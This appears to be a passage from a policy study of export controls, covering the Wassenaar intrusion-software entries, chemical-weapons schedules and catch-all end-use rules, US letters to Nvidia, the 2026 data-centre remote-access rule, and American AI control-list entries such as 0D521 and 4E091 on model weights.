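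The American proposal of May 2015, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, published in the Federal Register, confirmed much of this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated that the new entries included penetration-testing products and that the controlled technology included proprietary research on computer vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Exporters would need a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no licence exceptions, and would have to give BIS the relevant source code if it asked. BIS would look favourably on applications to export to most subsidiaries of American companies and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

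BIS also proposed a presumption of denial for any item that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a computer, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Security firms look for such flaws to get them fixed. A company with researchers in several countries might have needed licences to share findings with its own staff. BIS asked companies how many applications for deemed exports they expected to file.

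BIS received 264 comments according to the Federal Register page, and almost 300 according to its own *Information Security Controls* (2021). BIS sorted the criticisms into three groups. Many commenters found the entries too broad and technically wrong about the items they were meant to describe. Many expected a heavy licensing burden on legitimate business, and many thought the control on technology for developing intrusion software could cripple security research. eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research* lists Cisco, Google, Symantec and FireEye among the critics and reports that the Commerce Department pulled the proposal in late July, within days of the comment deadline.

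Access Now was probably right that some of the alarm came from misreading the entry, since a researcher who only shared a malware sample had little to fear from it. But BIS's own account of the scope supported the complaint about penetration testing and proprietary research, so the entry's wording was broader than its narrow aim.

Bratus and colleagues suggested replacing the concept of intrusion software with "exfiltration software", roughly software that sends out data it did not create without informed permission from the data's creator or the computer's user or administrator. Surveillance requires someone to receive the data, so this definition would have targeted spyware sellers more directly, and it would not have covered Detours. An inspector could check whether a program asks for permission, but not always whether the person who gave it had the right to do so.

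### The 2017 amendments and licence exception ACE

The United States went back to Wassenaar and obtained three changes, published in December 2017. The members added the words "command and control" to the hardware and software entries to focus them on systems that direct malicious software remotely. They exempted technology that people exchange to report a weakness or respond to a cyber incident. They also exempted products that only deliver basic software updates. They did not change the definition of intrusion software, which Microsoft had called the primary challenge of the control and wanted replaced or substantially modified.

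BIS issued its rule in October 2021. It took effect the following March, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2022). The rule added the amended entries to the American list and created a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which covers most destinations. Whether ACE applies depends mainly on the customer. The table shows how the current text, in the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, applies to one commercial penetration-testing suite. "No" means the seller must find another exception or apply for a licence.

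| Customer | Can the seller use ACE? |
|---|---|
| Private company in Germany | Yes |
| Bank or hospital in China | Yes |
| Private software company in China | Only for reporting weaknesses or responding to incidents |
| Police force in China | No |
| Government ministry in Israel | No |
| National incident response team in Israel | Yes, for incidents, reports of weaknesses and related investigations |
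| Anyone in Iran | No |
| Anyone, anywhere, if the seller has reason to know that they will use it on a system without its owner's authorisation | No |

Every row involves the same program, classified on the control list as a penetration-testing suite, and the decision about the sale depends on other facts. Some of these are easy to establish, such as whether a state holds at least 25% of the voting shares in a foreign telephone company, which would make the company a government customer. The last row is harder because the seller has to judge what the customer will do.

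Even what counted as an export was unclear. In BIS's *Cybersecurity Items EAR FAQs* (2022), one questioner tests the networks of overseas clients, sometimes from a server in the United States, sometimes with software written on the client's own machines during the exercise, and sometimes from a laptop carried abroad. The questioner asks whether any of this needs a licence.

Many hacking tools also encrypt, so they fit two categories, and BIS decided that the encryption category would prevail if a tool had certain information-security functions. A control list needs such priority rules to keep its classes from overlapping. But the ENC exception had no end-use restriction like the one in ACE, so sellers could have avoided that restriction if their tools came under the encryption category. In May 2022 BIS added a matching restriction to ENC. Thompson Hine's *BIS Finalizes Cybersecurity Export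 Control Rule* (2022) quotes the new wording, which bars use of the exception when a seller knows, or has reason to know, of an unauthorised use.

The American record does not clearly show whether the control restrained surveillance sellers. The United States had no intrusion software entry in force until 2022, more than eight years after Wassenaar agreed on one, though American encryption rules covered many of the same products. FinFisher and Hacking Team were European companies, so the control's effect on them depended on European licensing decisions. The EU later added a catch-all rule for cyber-surveillance. BIS did not expect its rule to stop much trade. Under the older entries that the rule amended, customs data for 2020 showed 980 shipments worth $39 million, of which only 120 would have needed a licence. BIS had no shipment data for the new intrusion entries, so it started its estimate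 from total American exports of telecommunications, computer and information services.

### Design and intent

The drafters had hoped to avoid questions of intent by describing a technical capability. Bratus (2015) argues in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* that they failed because of the word "standard". A program's standard execution path is the one its developers meant it to follow, and nobody can reliably identify that path from the code. Counting how often a program takes each path does not help, because developers deliberately include features that rarely run. Some of these later turn out to be security holes, and the developers then say they never meant the program to behave that way.

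Bratus also doubts that the other half of the definition, about defeating protection, narrows it much. Defenders have little interest in exploits that existing protections stop, so they mostly study those that get through. They sometimes have to defeat protections themselves, because ransomware uses protections to keep victims from repairing their machines. And a patch that fixes a vulnerability changes a program's execution by adding instructions from outside, just as an attack does.

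Bratus's point about "standard" concerns what the attacked program's developers intended. The last row of the ACE table adds what the person running the tool intends and whether the target's owner has agreed. Neither fact is in the tool's code, just as the commands that probe a login page can be the same whether or not the site's owner asked for them. Anthropic has the same problem when it blocks cyber requests to its model Fable 5, because the text of a request seldom proves who owns the target.

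Encryption is easier to class because the function belongs to the product. A messaging app with 256-bit keys encrypts messages the same way for a dissident and a drug dealer, so the developer can truthfully declare its encryption before either of them installs it. Under the primary-function test, officials do consider purpose, but it is the purpose of a product they can examine. The maker of a penetration-testing suite can likewise declare which attacks it includes, though it cannot declare in advance that every customer will have permission to use them.

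## Chemicals and catch-all rules: control by purpose, user and end use

The seller of a penetration-testing suite has to judge what each customer will do with it. Chemical companies have had a similar problem for much longer, because many ingredients of poison gas are ordinary industrial materials. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned such weapons since 1997, addresses this problem with both lists and a general rule. The lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals companies and governments must declare. The rule, called the general purpose criterion, determines what is forbidden and applies to every toxic chemical, listed or not.

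### The schedules and the general purpose criterion

The criterion is part of Article II's definition of a chemical weapon, which the European project ASSET reproduces. Toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) count as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if the types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and domestic riot control.

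Write x for a toxic chemical or precursor, q for the quantity someone holds, p for the purpose, and P for the set of permitted purposes. The holding is lawful only if

p ∈ P, and x and q are consistent with p.

A laboratory can identify the chemical x from a sample, and anyone with a scale can measure the quantity q. But the purpose p has to be inferred from other evidence, such as the holder's orders, equipment and customers. The condition on quantity helps, since a company with 500 tonnes of a precursor and orders that require only six would have to explain the excess.

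The schedules depend on x alone, so a supplier can declare the class before a sale. They reflect both how dangerous each chemical is and what inspectors can reasonably ask of industry. India's national authority for the Convention (NACWC) explains in *Fundamental Provisions* that the selection took account of toxicity, past use in chemical warfare and commercial utility. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with "little or no peaceful purpose", according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). The criteria for Schedule 3, reproduced in NACWC's *Annexure on Chemicals*, include the possibility of large-scale commercial production for permitted purposes. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, but it is in Schedule 3, the most lightly regulated, because industry uses so much of it to make plastics.

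| Class | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | A country may hold at most one tonne in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Plants declare what they make, process or use above a threshold, which for thiodiglycol is one tonne a year |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year |
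| Unscheduled discrete organic chemicals | Aspirin | Plants declare production above 200 tonnes a year in total, or 30 tonnes of a single chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

The last row is a kind of residual class, but inspectors can visit the larger plants in it. A pesticide factory may have equipment that could also make nerve agents, so the Convention can cover the plant even when none of its products is on a schedule. American export rules don't provide for comparable inspections of companies that make EAR99 goods.

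### Thiodiglycol

Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and textile dyes, and it is one chemical step from mustard gas. An ink maker that uses six tonnes of it a year must declare this through its national authority, because the threshold is one tonne. Routine international inspections of such sites start at ten tonnes, so the ink maker probably won't receive one. A printer who buys finished ink containing 5% thiodiglycol doesn't have to declare it, because the duty applies only to mixtures of more than 30%.

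Since April 2000, the Convention has banned its members from exporting Schedule 2 chemicals to countries outside it, such as North Korea, apart from some dilute products and consumer goods. Thiodiglycol is also on the US control list, under entry 1C350. A US exporter needs a licence to ship it to most countries outside the Australia Group, an association of governments that coordinate their controls on chemical and biological materials.

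Suppose a second company has 900 kilograms of thiodiglycol and has agreed to turn it into mustard gas for a militia. That amount is below the declaration threshold, but under Article II it is already a chemical weapon, while the ink maker's six tonnes are not.

A court can apply this distinction, at least after the fact. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, supplied Iraq with more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s, and Iraq used mustard gas against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians. In 2005, about twenty years after the shipments, a Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes, which required it to decide what he had known about the chemical's destination.

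### Novichok

The Novichok nerve agents were not on any schedule for the Convention's first 23 years. Soviet chemists began developing them in the 1970s. Vil Mirzayanov, who had worked in the programme, revealed its existence in 1992 and published chemical structures in a 2008 book. Governments still did not list the agents. One difficulty was that people could also learn from a public list what to make. According to a leaked 2009 cable, the US State Department told its diplomats to avoid discussing the book.

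In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia. The Convention already prohibited this. The agent counted as a chemical weapon without any amendment, because it was a toxic chemical and poisoning people is not a permitted purpose. But a laboratory making small amounts had no scheduled chemical to declare, and inspectors had no routine reason to look for it.

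The Convention's members agreed in November 2019 to add the agents to Schedule 1, and the decision took effect on 7 June 2020. This was the first change to the schedules. The drafters described whole chemical families to avoid listing compounds one by one, allowing certain side groups to vary in size up to ten carbon atoms.

Ten weeks later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. That October, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Convention's inspections, reported that the poison was similar in structure to two of the new entries but was not itself on the schedules. The new entries listed whole families of chemicals and still left this one out, but the general purpose criterion covered it.

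The criterion is much more useful for establishing that someone has broken the rules than for finding violators. A member state can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, listed or not, but no state did so in the Convention's first 25 years. For most unlisted chemicals, enforcement depends on national police and customs officers, who need some reason to be suspicious.

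### From Iraq's purchases to catch-all rules

Export officials added a purpose test to their own lists after seeing how Iraq bought equipment. In April 1990, British customs officers seized large steel tubes that Iraq had ordered as petrochemical pipes. The tubes were sections of an enormous gun. That July, the US government stopped Consarc, a New Jersey company, from shipping furnaces that Iraq said it needed to make artificial limbs. Similar furnaces can melt metals for nuclear weapons.

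On 13 December 1990, four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. Under the regulations that followed, an exporter needed a licence for unlisted goods if it knew they were for chemical or biological weapons or missiles, or if the government told it that a licence was required. American rules already treated nuclear end uses similarly. The European Community adopted a catch-all rule in 1994. Between 2002 and 2004, the international groups that coordinate controls on chemicals, missiles, nuclear equipment and conventional arms each committed their members to some version of it.

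The American rules are now in Part 744 of the export regulations. Separate sections cover nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological end uses, as well as military users, supercomputers and advanced chip factories. The section on military end uses covers nearly all goods bound for Russia, but for China only those on a supplementary list. Part 744 also contains the Entity List rules, under which an export needs a licence if the buyer is listed.

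### What triggers a catch-all rule

Take the cheap milling machine again, the one whose precision is too low for the control list. Suppose a foreign engineering firm orders one and will use it to make missile casings. The American seller may need a licence for any of four reasons, in descending order of how much the seller knows:

1. The seller has positive knowledge. The buyer's email mentions the missile programme, for example.
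2. The seller has reason to know. The regulations define knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability", which officials can infer if a seller consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them.
3. The seller sees red flags. The buyer claims to make garden furniture but asks for a fixture that holds long metal cylinders. A red flag does not itself prove knowledge, but the seller must look into it, and a seller who ships without resolving the question may later be held to have known.
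4. The government informs the seller. BIS sends an "is informed" letter, which states that a licence is now necessary because of an unacceptable risk that the goods will go to a forbidden end use.

The letter removes any doubt about whether the seller has knowledge in the transactions it describes. Officials may give this notice orally if they confirm it in writing within two working days. The regulations also state that not receiving a letter is no excuse, so a seller who knows about the missiles must comply without waiting for one from BIS.

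Article 4 of the EU's Regulation 2021/821 requires a licence to export unlisted goods if the authorities tell the exporter that the goods are or may be for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in an embargoed country, or for use as parts in illegally exported arms. An exporter who is aware of such a use must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. In the United States, the exporter's knowledge creates the licence requirement directly.

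Article 5 applies the same procedure to unlisted cyber-surveillance items where the concern is internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. As a technical condition, the items must be "specially designed" for covert surveillance of people through their data or communications. A general-purpose database would normally fail that condition even if a secret police force used it. In its 2024 guidelines, the Commission interprets "aware" as positive knowledge, so the mere possibility of misuse is not enough, but it also expects exporters to make inquiries.

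These rules differ even between EU member states. Both articles let a member state also require a licence when the exporter has grounds for suspicion. Germany has an additional rule for unlisted goods for nuclear plants in nine countries, including Iran, Pakistan and Israel. The same pump, sold to the same buyer with the same documents, can therefore need a licence when exported from one member state but not from another. Member states do notify each other of refusals, and if one has recently refused a sale, the others must consult it before approving an essentially identical one.

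### The letters to Nvidia

On 26 August 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China or Russia. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the government cited the risk of military use or diversion to a military user. The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that matched the A100 in both arithmetic performance and data exchange. It could affect about $400 million in sales to China that Nvidia had expected that quarter. Six weeks later BIS published the general rule, with its entry for advanced chips.

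The 2025 letter concerned the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China after BIS tightened that entry in 2023. The H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its total processing performance is 148 × 16 = 2,368. The entry's lower tier started at 2,400, or at 1,600 for denser chips than the H20, so the list did not cover it. But the H20 moves data to and from its memory very quickly, which is valuable for running large models, and neither of the list's two measures included memory bandwidth. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any other chip with the same memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. This time the stated risk was use in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell and purchases it had committed to.

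Both letters relied on the authority to control end uses, but they described products by their performance and applied to every customer in China, including a hospital that wanted to read X-rays. In effect, officials were writing new list entries for one company without a public comment period or waiting for other governments to agree. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, received its own letters, and Anthropic received one in June 2026.

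BIS can quickly impose or withdraw a licence requirement by letter. In May 2025 it told the largest suppliers of chip-design software that they needed licences for China, and it lifted the requirement in early July, after a trade agreement. By August it was also granting licences for the H20. The chips and the software had not changed, and nobody had announced a new finding about their military use.

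### What the refusals and prosecutions show

The closest American figure to a count of catch-all refusals is the 110 refusals of EAR99 goods in 2020, but it also includes refusals based on an embargo or a name on the Entity List. It leaves out sales that exporters quietly dropped after a red flag and, most importantly, sales to buyers who lied well enough that nobody applied for a licence. A small number of refusals could mean that forbidden purchases are rare or that officials hardly ever hear of them.

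Prosecutions show what it takes to catch one. In 2003 Asher Karni, a trader in South Africa, ordered 200 triggered spark gaps from an American manufacturer. Hospitals use these high-speed electrical switches in machines that break up kidney stones, but the switches can also detonate nuclear weapons. Exporting them to South Africa required no licence, but exporting them to Pakistan, where Karni meant to send them, did. A hospital would want only a handful, so an order for 200 was clearly suspicious. An informant also tipped off investigators, who had the manufacturer disable the first 66 switches before shipping them. Karni pleaded guilty and was sentenced to three years in prison.

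A more recent case involved Cadence Design Systems, a California company whose chip-design software works equally well for telephones and weapons computers. In 2025 it agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to China's National University of Defense Technology. The university had been on the Entity List since 2015 because of its supercomputers, which American officials linked to nuclear weapons work. It bought under another name, and employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew who the real customer was. Prosecutors had to prove who the customer was and what the employees knew, but not what anyone had designed with the tools.

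This is why officials so often restrict named users instead of uses. A name is easier to establish than a purpose, but a buyer can change its name quickly, and officials still have to add it to the list. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis, describes reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. Officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. The department added it to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, after months of delay and a public scandal.

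### The November 2026 rule on data centres

Megaspeed's business was possible partly because renting out a computer did not count as exporting it. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over the internet, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

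*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, narrows this gap by controlling the chips that go into the data centre. An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that a data centre anywhere will give a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. BIS considers each application on its merits.

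"Significant" has a number. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, it means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance. The A100 rates 4,992, so for n of these chips the condition is

4,992 × n > 12,000,000,

which n = 2,404 is just enough to satisfy. With the faster H100, about 760 chips would do. An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over several buildings, because the rule adds together data centres that share resources and balance their workloads as a unified whole.

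The rule also applies after the chips are sold. Suppose a Brazilian data centre buys 3,000 A100s to serve local banks, and a year later rents them all to a subsidiary of a Chinese company. The exporter has not broken the rule, but the operator now needs a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get one. This addresses a weakness of the older computer controls, under which a customer's statement could become out of date soon after delivery.

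The provisions described so far classify by quantity and by user. A diligent operator can establish both, although a chain of shell companies may hide the ultimate parent company. The rule also makes an exception based on use, so the licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that these functions "do not pose the same national security threat" as training and running advanced models.

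Here American officials are trying to divide general-purpose computing by what it computes, which their predecessors avoided in the 1990s. For example, a Chinese social media company's rental of 3,000 A100s in Indonesia is exempt if the company uses them to rank videos, but not if it trains a language model on them. The chips, the building, the customer and the invoice can be the same in both cases, and the company may well want to do both in the same week.

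An operator can ask the customer to promise and look for rough signs in the pattern of use, but the two kinds of work are getting harder to tell apart. Engineers at Meta reported in 2024 that they had built recommenders on a variant of the transformer, the design behind language models, and had trained them on long sequences of user actions, much as others train language models on text. Reliably telling such a job from a language model would probably require inspecting the code or the data, which customers have good commercial reasons to refuse.

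The exemption also depends on which harms count as threats. In 2024 Congress passed a law to force the sale of TikTok's American business, and one of the main concerns was that China could influence the public through the app's recommendation algorithm. A recommender may pose no risk in weapons design and still worry the same government for another reason. The BIS exemption is based on the system's function in a data centre, and a different choice of harms would have put the recommender in a different class.

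Unlike the letters to Nvidia, this rule appeared in the Federal Register, and companies had 60 days to comment on it. Its origins were still unusual. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reported the Commerce Department's announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier data-centre arrangements significant but contestable, which suggests that operators who thought they had followed the old rules may still be able to argue that they did.

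### What a purpose rule needs

All these rules assume that the government can hold the supplier responsible, and that the supplier can pause a transaction to ask questions, identify the user, and learn or reasonably infer the use. A sale of thiodiglycol usually meets these conditions. So does a data-centre contract, and the operator can repeat the checks while the contract runs.

A model offered over the internet resembles the data centre in this respect, because its provider can see the requests and close the account. Once the developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, anyone can copy them from someone else, so the developer has no later orders to check for suspicious customers. An end-use rule still allows a user who is caught to be punished, as the Convention does, but the developer's only decision at release is whether to release the model at all.

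Exporters have long complained that catch-all rules are vague and leave too much to officials. A company cannot measure whether its awareness of a probability was "high" the way it can measure a spindle, and it may learn the government's view only when it is under investigation. Small companies have fewer people to investigate foreign buyers. The letters of 2025 strengthen the complaint, because a requirement that disappears after a trade agreement seems to have been partly about trade.

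Defenders of catch-all rules reply that no list can anticipate everything, and past cases support them. Iraq described its purchases as pipes and medical equipment, chemists kept finding nerve agents that the schedules did not name, and Nvidia twice designed chips to fit just under a published limit. When a rule has exact limits, a determined buyer can work out how to stay just outside them. Adding entries faster would help, but the Novichok agents took more than a year and a half to reach the schedules after the Salisbury attack, despite worldwide attention.

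The complaint and the reply concern different uses of rules. Thousands of honest exporters can use a list to find out what to do without anyone asking about their customers, and vague rules are bad for this. A catch-all rule lets a government act on something it has learned about a particular buyer or product. It has to be somewhat vague to do this, and it works poorly when nobody has learned anything.

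## AI on American and Chinese control lists, 2018 to 2026

Since 2018, American and Chinese officials have repeatedly tried to write control-list entries for AI. They have sorted it by field of research, by function, by the amount of computation used to train a model and, in the latest Chinese draft, by several features at once. Neither government has yet put an entry for general-purpose models into regular use, so most of the evidence comes from the wording of the entries and the reasons officials gave for them.

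### The 2018 notice

In August 2018 Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which required the executive branch to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. That November, BIS asked the public how to recognise them. It named 14 fields in which to look for them, including biotechnology, quantum computing and AI. Under AI it listed 11 subfields: neural networks, evolutionary computation, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), computer vision, expert systems, speech and audio processing, natural language processing, planning, audio and video manipulation, AI cloud technologies, and AI chipsets.

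These subfields overlap heavily. Some are methods, some are tasks, and the last two are a way of supplying AI and the hardware it runs on. A phone's voice assistant belongs to at least four of them, because it recognises speech, interprets language, uses neural networks and runs largely in the cloud. A general-purpose model belongs to most of them.

The subfields also had no control parameters. Engineers would readily agree that computer vision includes both a missile's guidance camera and a machine that sorts tomatoes, but that classification does not help in deciding which of the two should need a licence.

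BIS received more than 200 comments. Companies and universities objected that the subfields covered ordinary products and textbook methods, and that foreign competitors had the same techniques. They also worried that, under the rules on deemed exports, a laboratory might need a licence before a foreign student could work on its code. Some of this alarm was premature, because BIS was asking which technologies within each field mattered and had not proposed to control any whole field.

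BIS never turned the eleven subfields into list entries. In 2022 it also stopped labelling technologies as "emerging" or "foundational", because it had found that arguments over the label delayed the controls.

### Entry 0D521

In January 2020, BIS created its first AI entry, 0D521, in its temporary series of codes. The entry was very narrow, covering only software "specially designed" to train neural networks to analyse geospatial imagery (pictures of the ground from satellites and aircraft). Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada.

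Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, set out the entry's four criteria. A program had to meet all of them:

1. It has a graphical interface for identifying objects in geospatial imagery.
2. It makes the positive samples, the pictures that contain the object, more alike by standardising their scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trains a deep convolutional neural network, a design widely used for images, on positive and negative samples.
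4. It finds new examples with the trained network by matching their rotational pattern to that of the samples.

An analyst with such a program might mark a few hundred missile launchers in old photographs. The program would rotate the pictures to the same orientation, train a network on them and search new photographs for more launchers.

The analyst could instead give a satellite photograph to a present-day general-purpose model and ask in plain words where the launchers are. A model that finds them does the work the entry was meant to control, but the entry does not cover it. The model does not meet the third criterion, because it has already learned to recognise objects and does not train a network on the analyst's samples. It also does not meet the fourth, which depends on that trained network. Its developer also did not specially design it for geospatial work. A model that can write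 software could produce a program that meets all four criteria, and the entry would then probably cover the program but not the model that wrote it.

People were already getting around the criteria in 2023, apparently without trying to. Henderson and colleagues describe a demonstration that used only open-source software to adapt CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures to text, for satellite images. They conclude that controls this specific do not cover general-purpose models.

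Entry 0D521 would do well on most of the tests for a declarable class. The developer knows before release whether the program standardises rotation, and an official can check by reading the code. The entry fails on coverage because it describes only one method, and other methods can now do the same job.

Under the temporary series, officials have a year to write a permanent entry or persuade other governments to adopt the control. They can renew the temporary entry, but normally not beyond the third year. BIS renewed 0D521 in January 2021. On the ordinary timetable, it would have expired in January 2023, and the software would have returned to its previous class, most likely EAR99.

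### Flynn's objection

In 2020 Carrick Flynn, writing for CSET, advised against putting general-purpose AI software on the list. According to Henderson and colleagues, Flynn argued that people could evade such controls the same way they pirate software, and that the restrictions would harm innovation. Flynn recommended controlling hardware instead, because chips are much harder to copy.

The argument about piracy has held up well for models that their developers no longer control. In 2023 Meta gave its Llama model only to approved applicants, and someone soon put the parameters on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hardware controls were of little help after that. Henderson and colleagues note that hobbyists were running versions of Llama with billions of parameters on a MacBook, since using or adapting a finished model takes far less computing power than training one.

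The argument is weaker for a model that stays on its developer's own servers, because few people can access the file and the developer has strong commercial reasons to guard it. BIS tried to control these models five years later.

### Entry 4E091 and the choice of compute

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), best known for its limits on chip exports, also created entry 4E091 for model weights, the numbers set during training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model indefinitely, and can remove its safeguards more easily than someone who uses it over the internet.

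The entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more computational operations. Exporting them to any destination required a licence. BIS exempted companies in 18 allied places, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and would normally refuse licences elsewhere. It justified this strictness on the grounds that a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent access to all of a model's capabilities.

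BIS wanted to control capable models, but it measured the computation that went into them, which it called a "reasonable proxy" for performance. Researchers had found that a model's performance depends largely on its number of parameters, the size of its training dataset and the amount of computation. They disagreed about whether parameters or data mattered more, but agreed that for a given design, more computation goes with better performance.

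Compute also suits advance declaration. According to BIS, developers of advanced models fix a compute budget before training begins, so they know which side of the threshold a model will be on before they know anything about its abilities. An outsider can also make a rough check from the equipment. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16 bits. If training makes use of 40% of that, then n chips take

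10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × n) seconds.

With 30,000 chips, this comes to about 8.3 million seconds, or a little over three months. An inspector who finds a few hundred chips can be fairly sure the owner has not crossed the threshold there.

Officials also gave a reason for each side of the threshold, which GAO had spent years asking them to do for computers. They said controls on models below 10²⁶ operations would not work because these models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers. Government experts agreed that the next generation of models, above the threshold, would "significantly reduce the barriers" to activities that threaten national security. The first reason corresponds to the lower bound in the Stanford study of computer controls, and the second to the upper bound. The evidence for the second was weaker because it was a forecast.

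Training compute was an imperfect proxy for capability, as BIS partly acknowledged. It tracks performance "given a fixed model architecture", but architectures change. Elsewhere in the same rule, BIS explained that secret advances in algorithms had let developers of closed models get more capability from the same compute. Two models each trained with 10²⁶ operations could therefore differ considerably in capability. BIS promised to consider better measures when they appeared.

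The count included later training such as fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further for a particular purpose, but it excluded the collection and curation of training data. If a developer has a large model write millions of worked examples and trains a smaller model on them, the large model's work arguably qualifies as preparing data. The smaller model could then gain much of the larger one's skill while its official count stayed low.

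Training compute also doesn't show which skills a model has. A model trained mostly on biology papers and another trained mostly on poetry could use the same amount. BIS named chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and surveillance as its concerns, but a developer could classify a model under 4E091 without testing it for any of them.

### Open weights and the moving boundary

BIS exempted any model whose weights anyone could download. It knew of no such model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at the time, and it judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now". Small research groups use open weights to study safety, for example, and small companies had built many of the best translation programs on them. The regulations already exempted most published software. Oddly, a developer who needs a licence to send weights to a company in Brazil can publish them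 for anyone to download without one.

BIS defended the arrangement partly by letting the best open model move the boundary. Nobody would bother to steal a closed model, it reasoned, if a better one was free to download. Write C for the compute used to train a closed model, and N for the compute needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks. The entry covered the closed model only if

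C ≥ 10²⁶ and C ≥ N.

Suppose a company trains a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations when N is 8 × 10²⁵. The entry covers the model. A year later another developer, perhaps a Chinese competitor, publishes a model good enough to raise N to 3 × 10²⁶. From that day the entry no longer covers the closed model, though its weights have not changed and its developer may not know about the new model.

The boundary could also move back. Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level, so N could fall to 1.5 × 10²⁶ without anyone withdrawing the open model. The entry would then cover the closed model again. In the preamble to the rule, BIS said the exemption was for closed models less powerful than the best open one, but the formal note compared amounts of compute. A developer with unusually efficient methods might therefore stay below N with a closed model that is more capable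 than the best open one.

Exporters could decide for themselves whether they qualified, using BIS's published guidance or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or they could ask BIS for a ruling. In effect, officials would have had to keep estimating N for the whole industry from benchmark scores that developers try hard to raise.

The exemption for published weights also covered some fine-tuned models whose weights were kept private. A hospital that trained a downloaded open model on medical notes, for example, could keep the new weights private and still treat them as published under the BIS rule, if the additional training took no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of N, whichever was larger. The 25% limit applied whenever N exceeded 8 × 10²⁵.

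For example, suppose the best open model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and N is also 9 × 10²⁵. The allowance is 25% of that, or 2.25 × 10²⁵. If a company adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations, its private model totals 1.1 × 10²⁶ and is exempt despite being above the main threshold. If a company adds 3 × 10²⁵, it exceeds the allowance, and the entry covers its private model. Nobody could tell the two models apart by using them, so an inspector would need the training records.

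The entry also covered weights produced abroad with advanced chips subject to US rules. According to *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, these weights stayed covered after fine-tuning or quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely. This is a sensible way to treat small modifications, because otherwise a developer could escape the entry by quantizing the weights.

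None of this restricted customers who used a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send the model requests. A foreign company could have a listed model write code without a licence, as long as the weights stayed where they were. Entry 4E091 controlled possession of the weights, to prevent theft and the removal of safeguards, and did not limit the tasks a customer could give the model.

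### Eighteen months without enforcement

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department, under a new administration, announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, however, and GAO examined the announcement at Senator Elizabeth Warren's request. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO decided on 12 May 2026 that the instruction not to enforce was a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking their exports against the old rule, because the government has five years to bring a case. A developer could therefore be fairly confident that nobody would prosecute it for exporting a listed model, but could not be as sure that the export was lawful.

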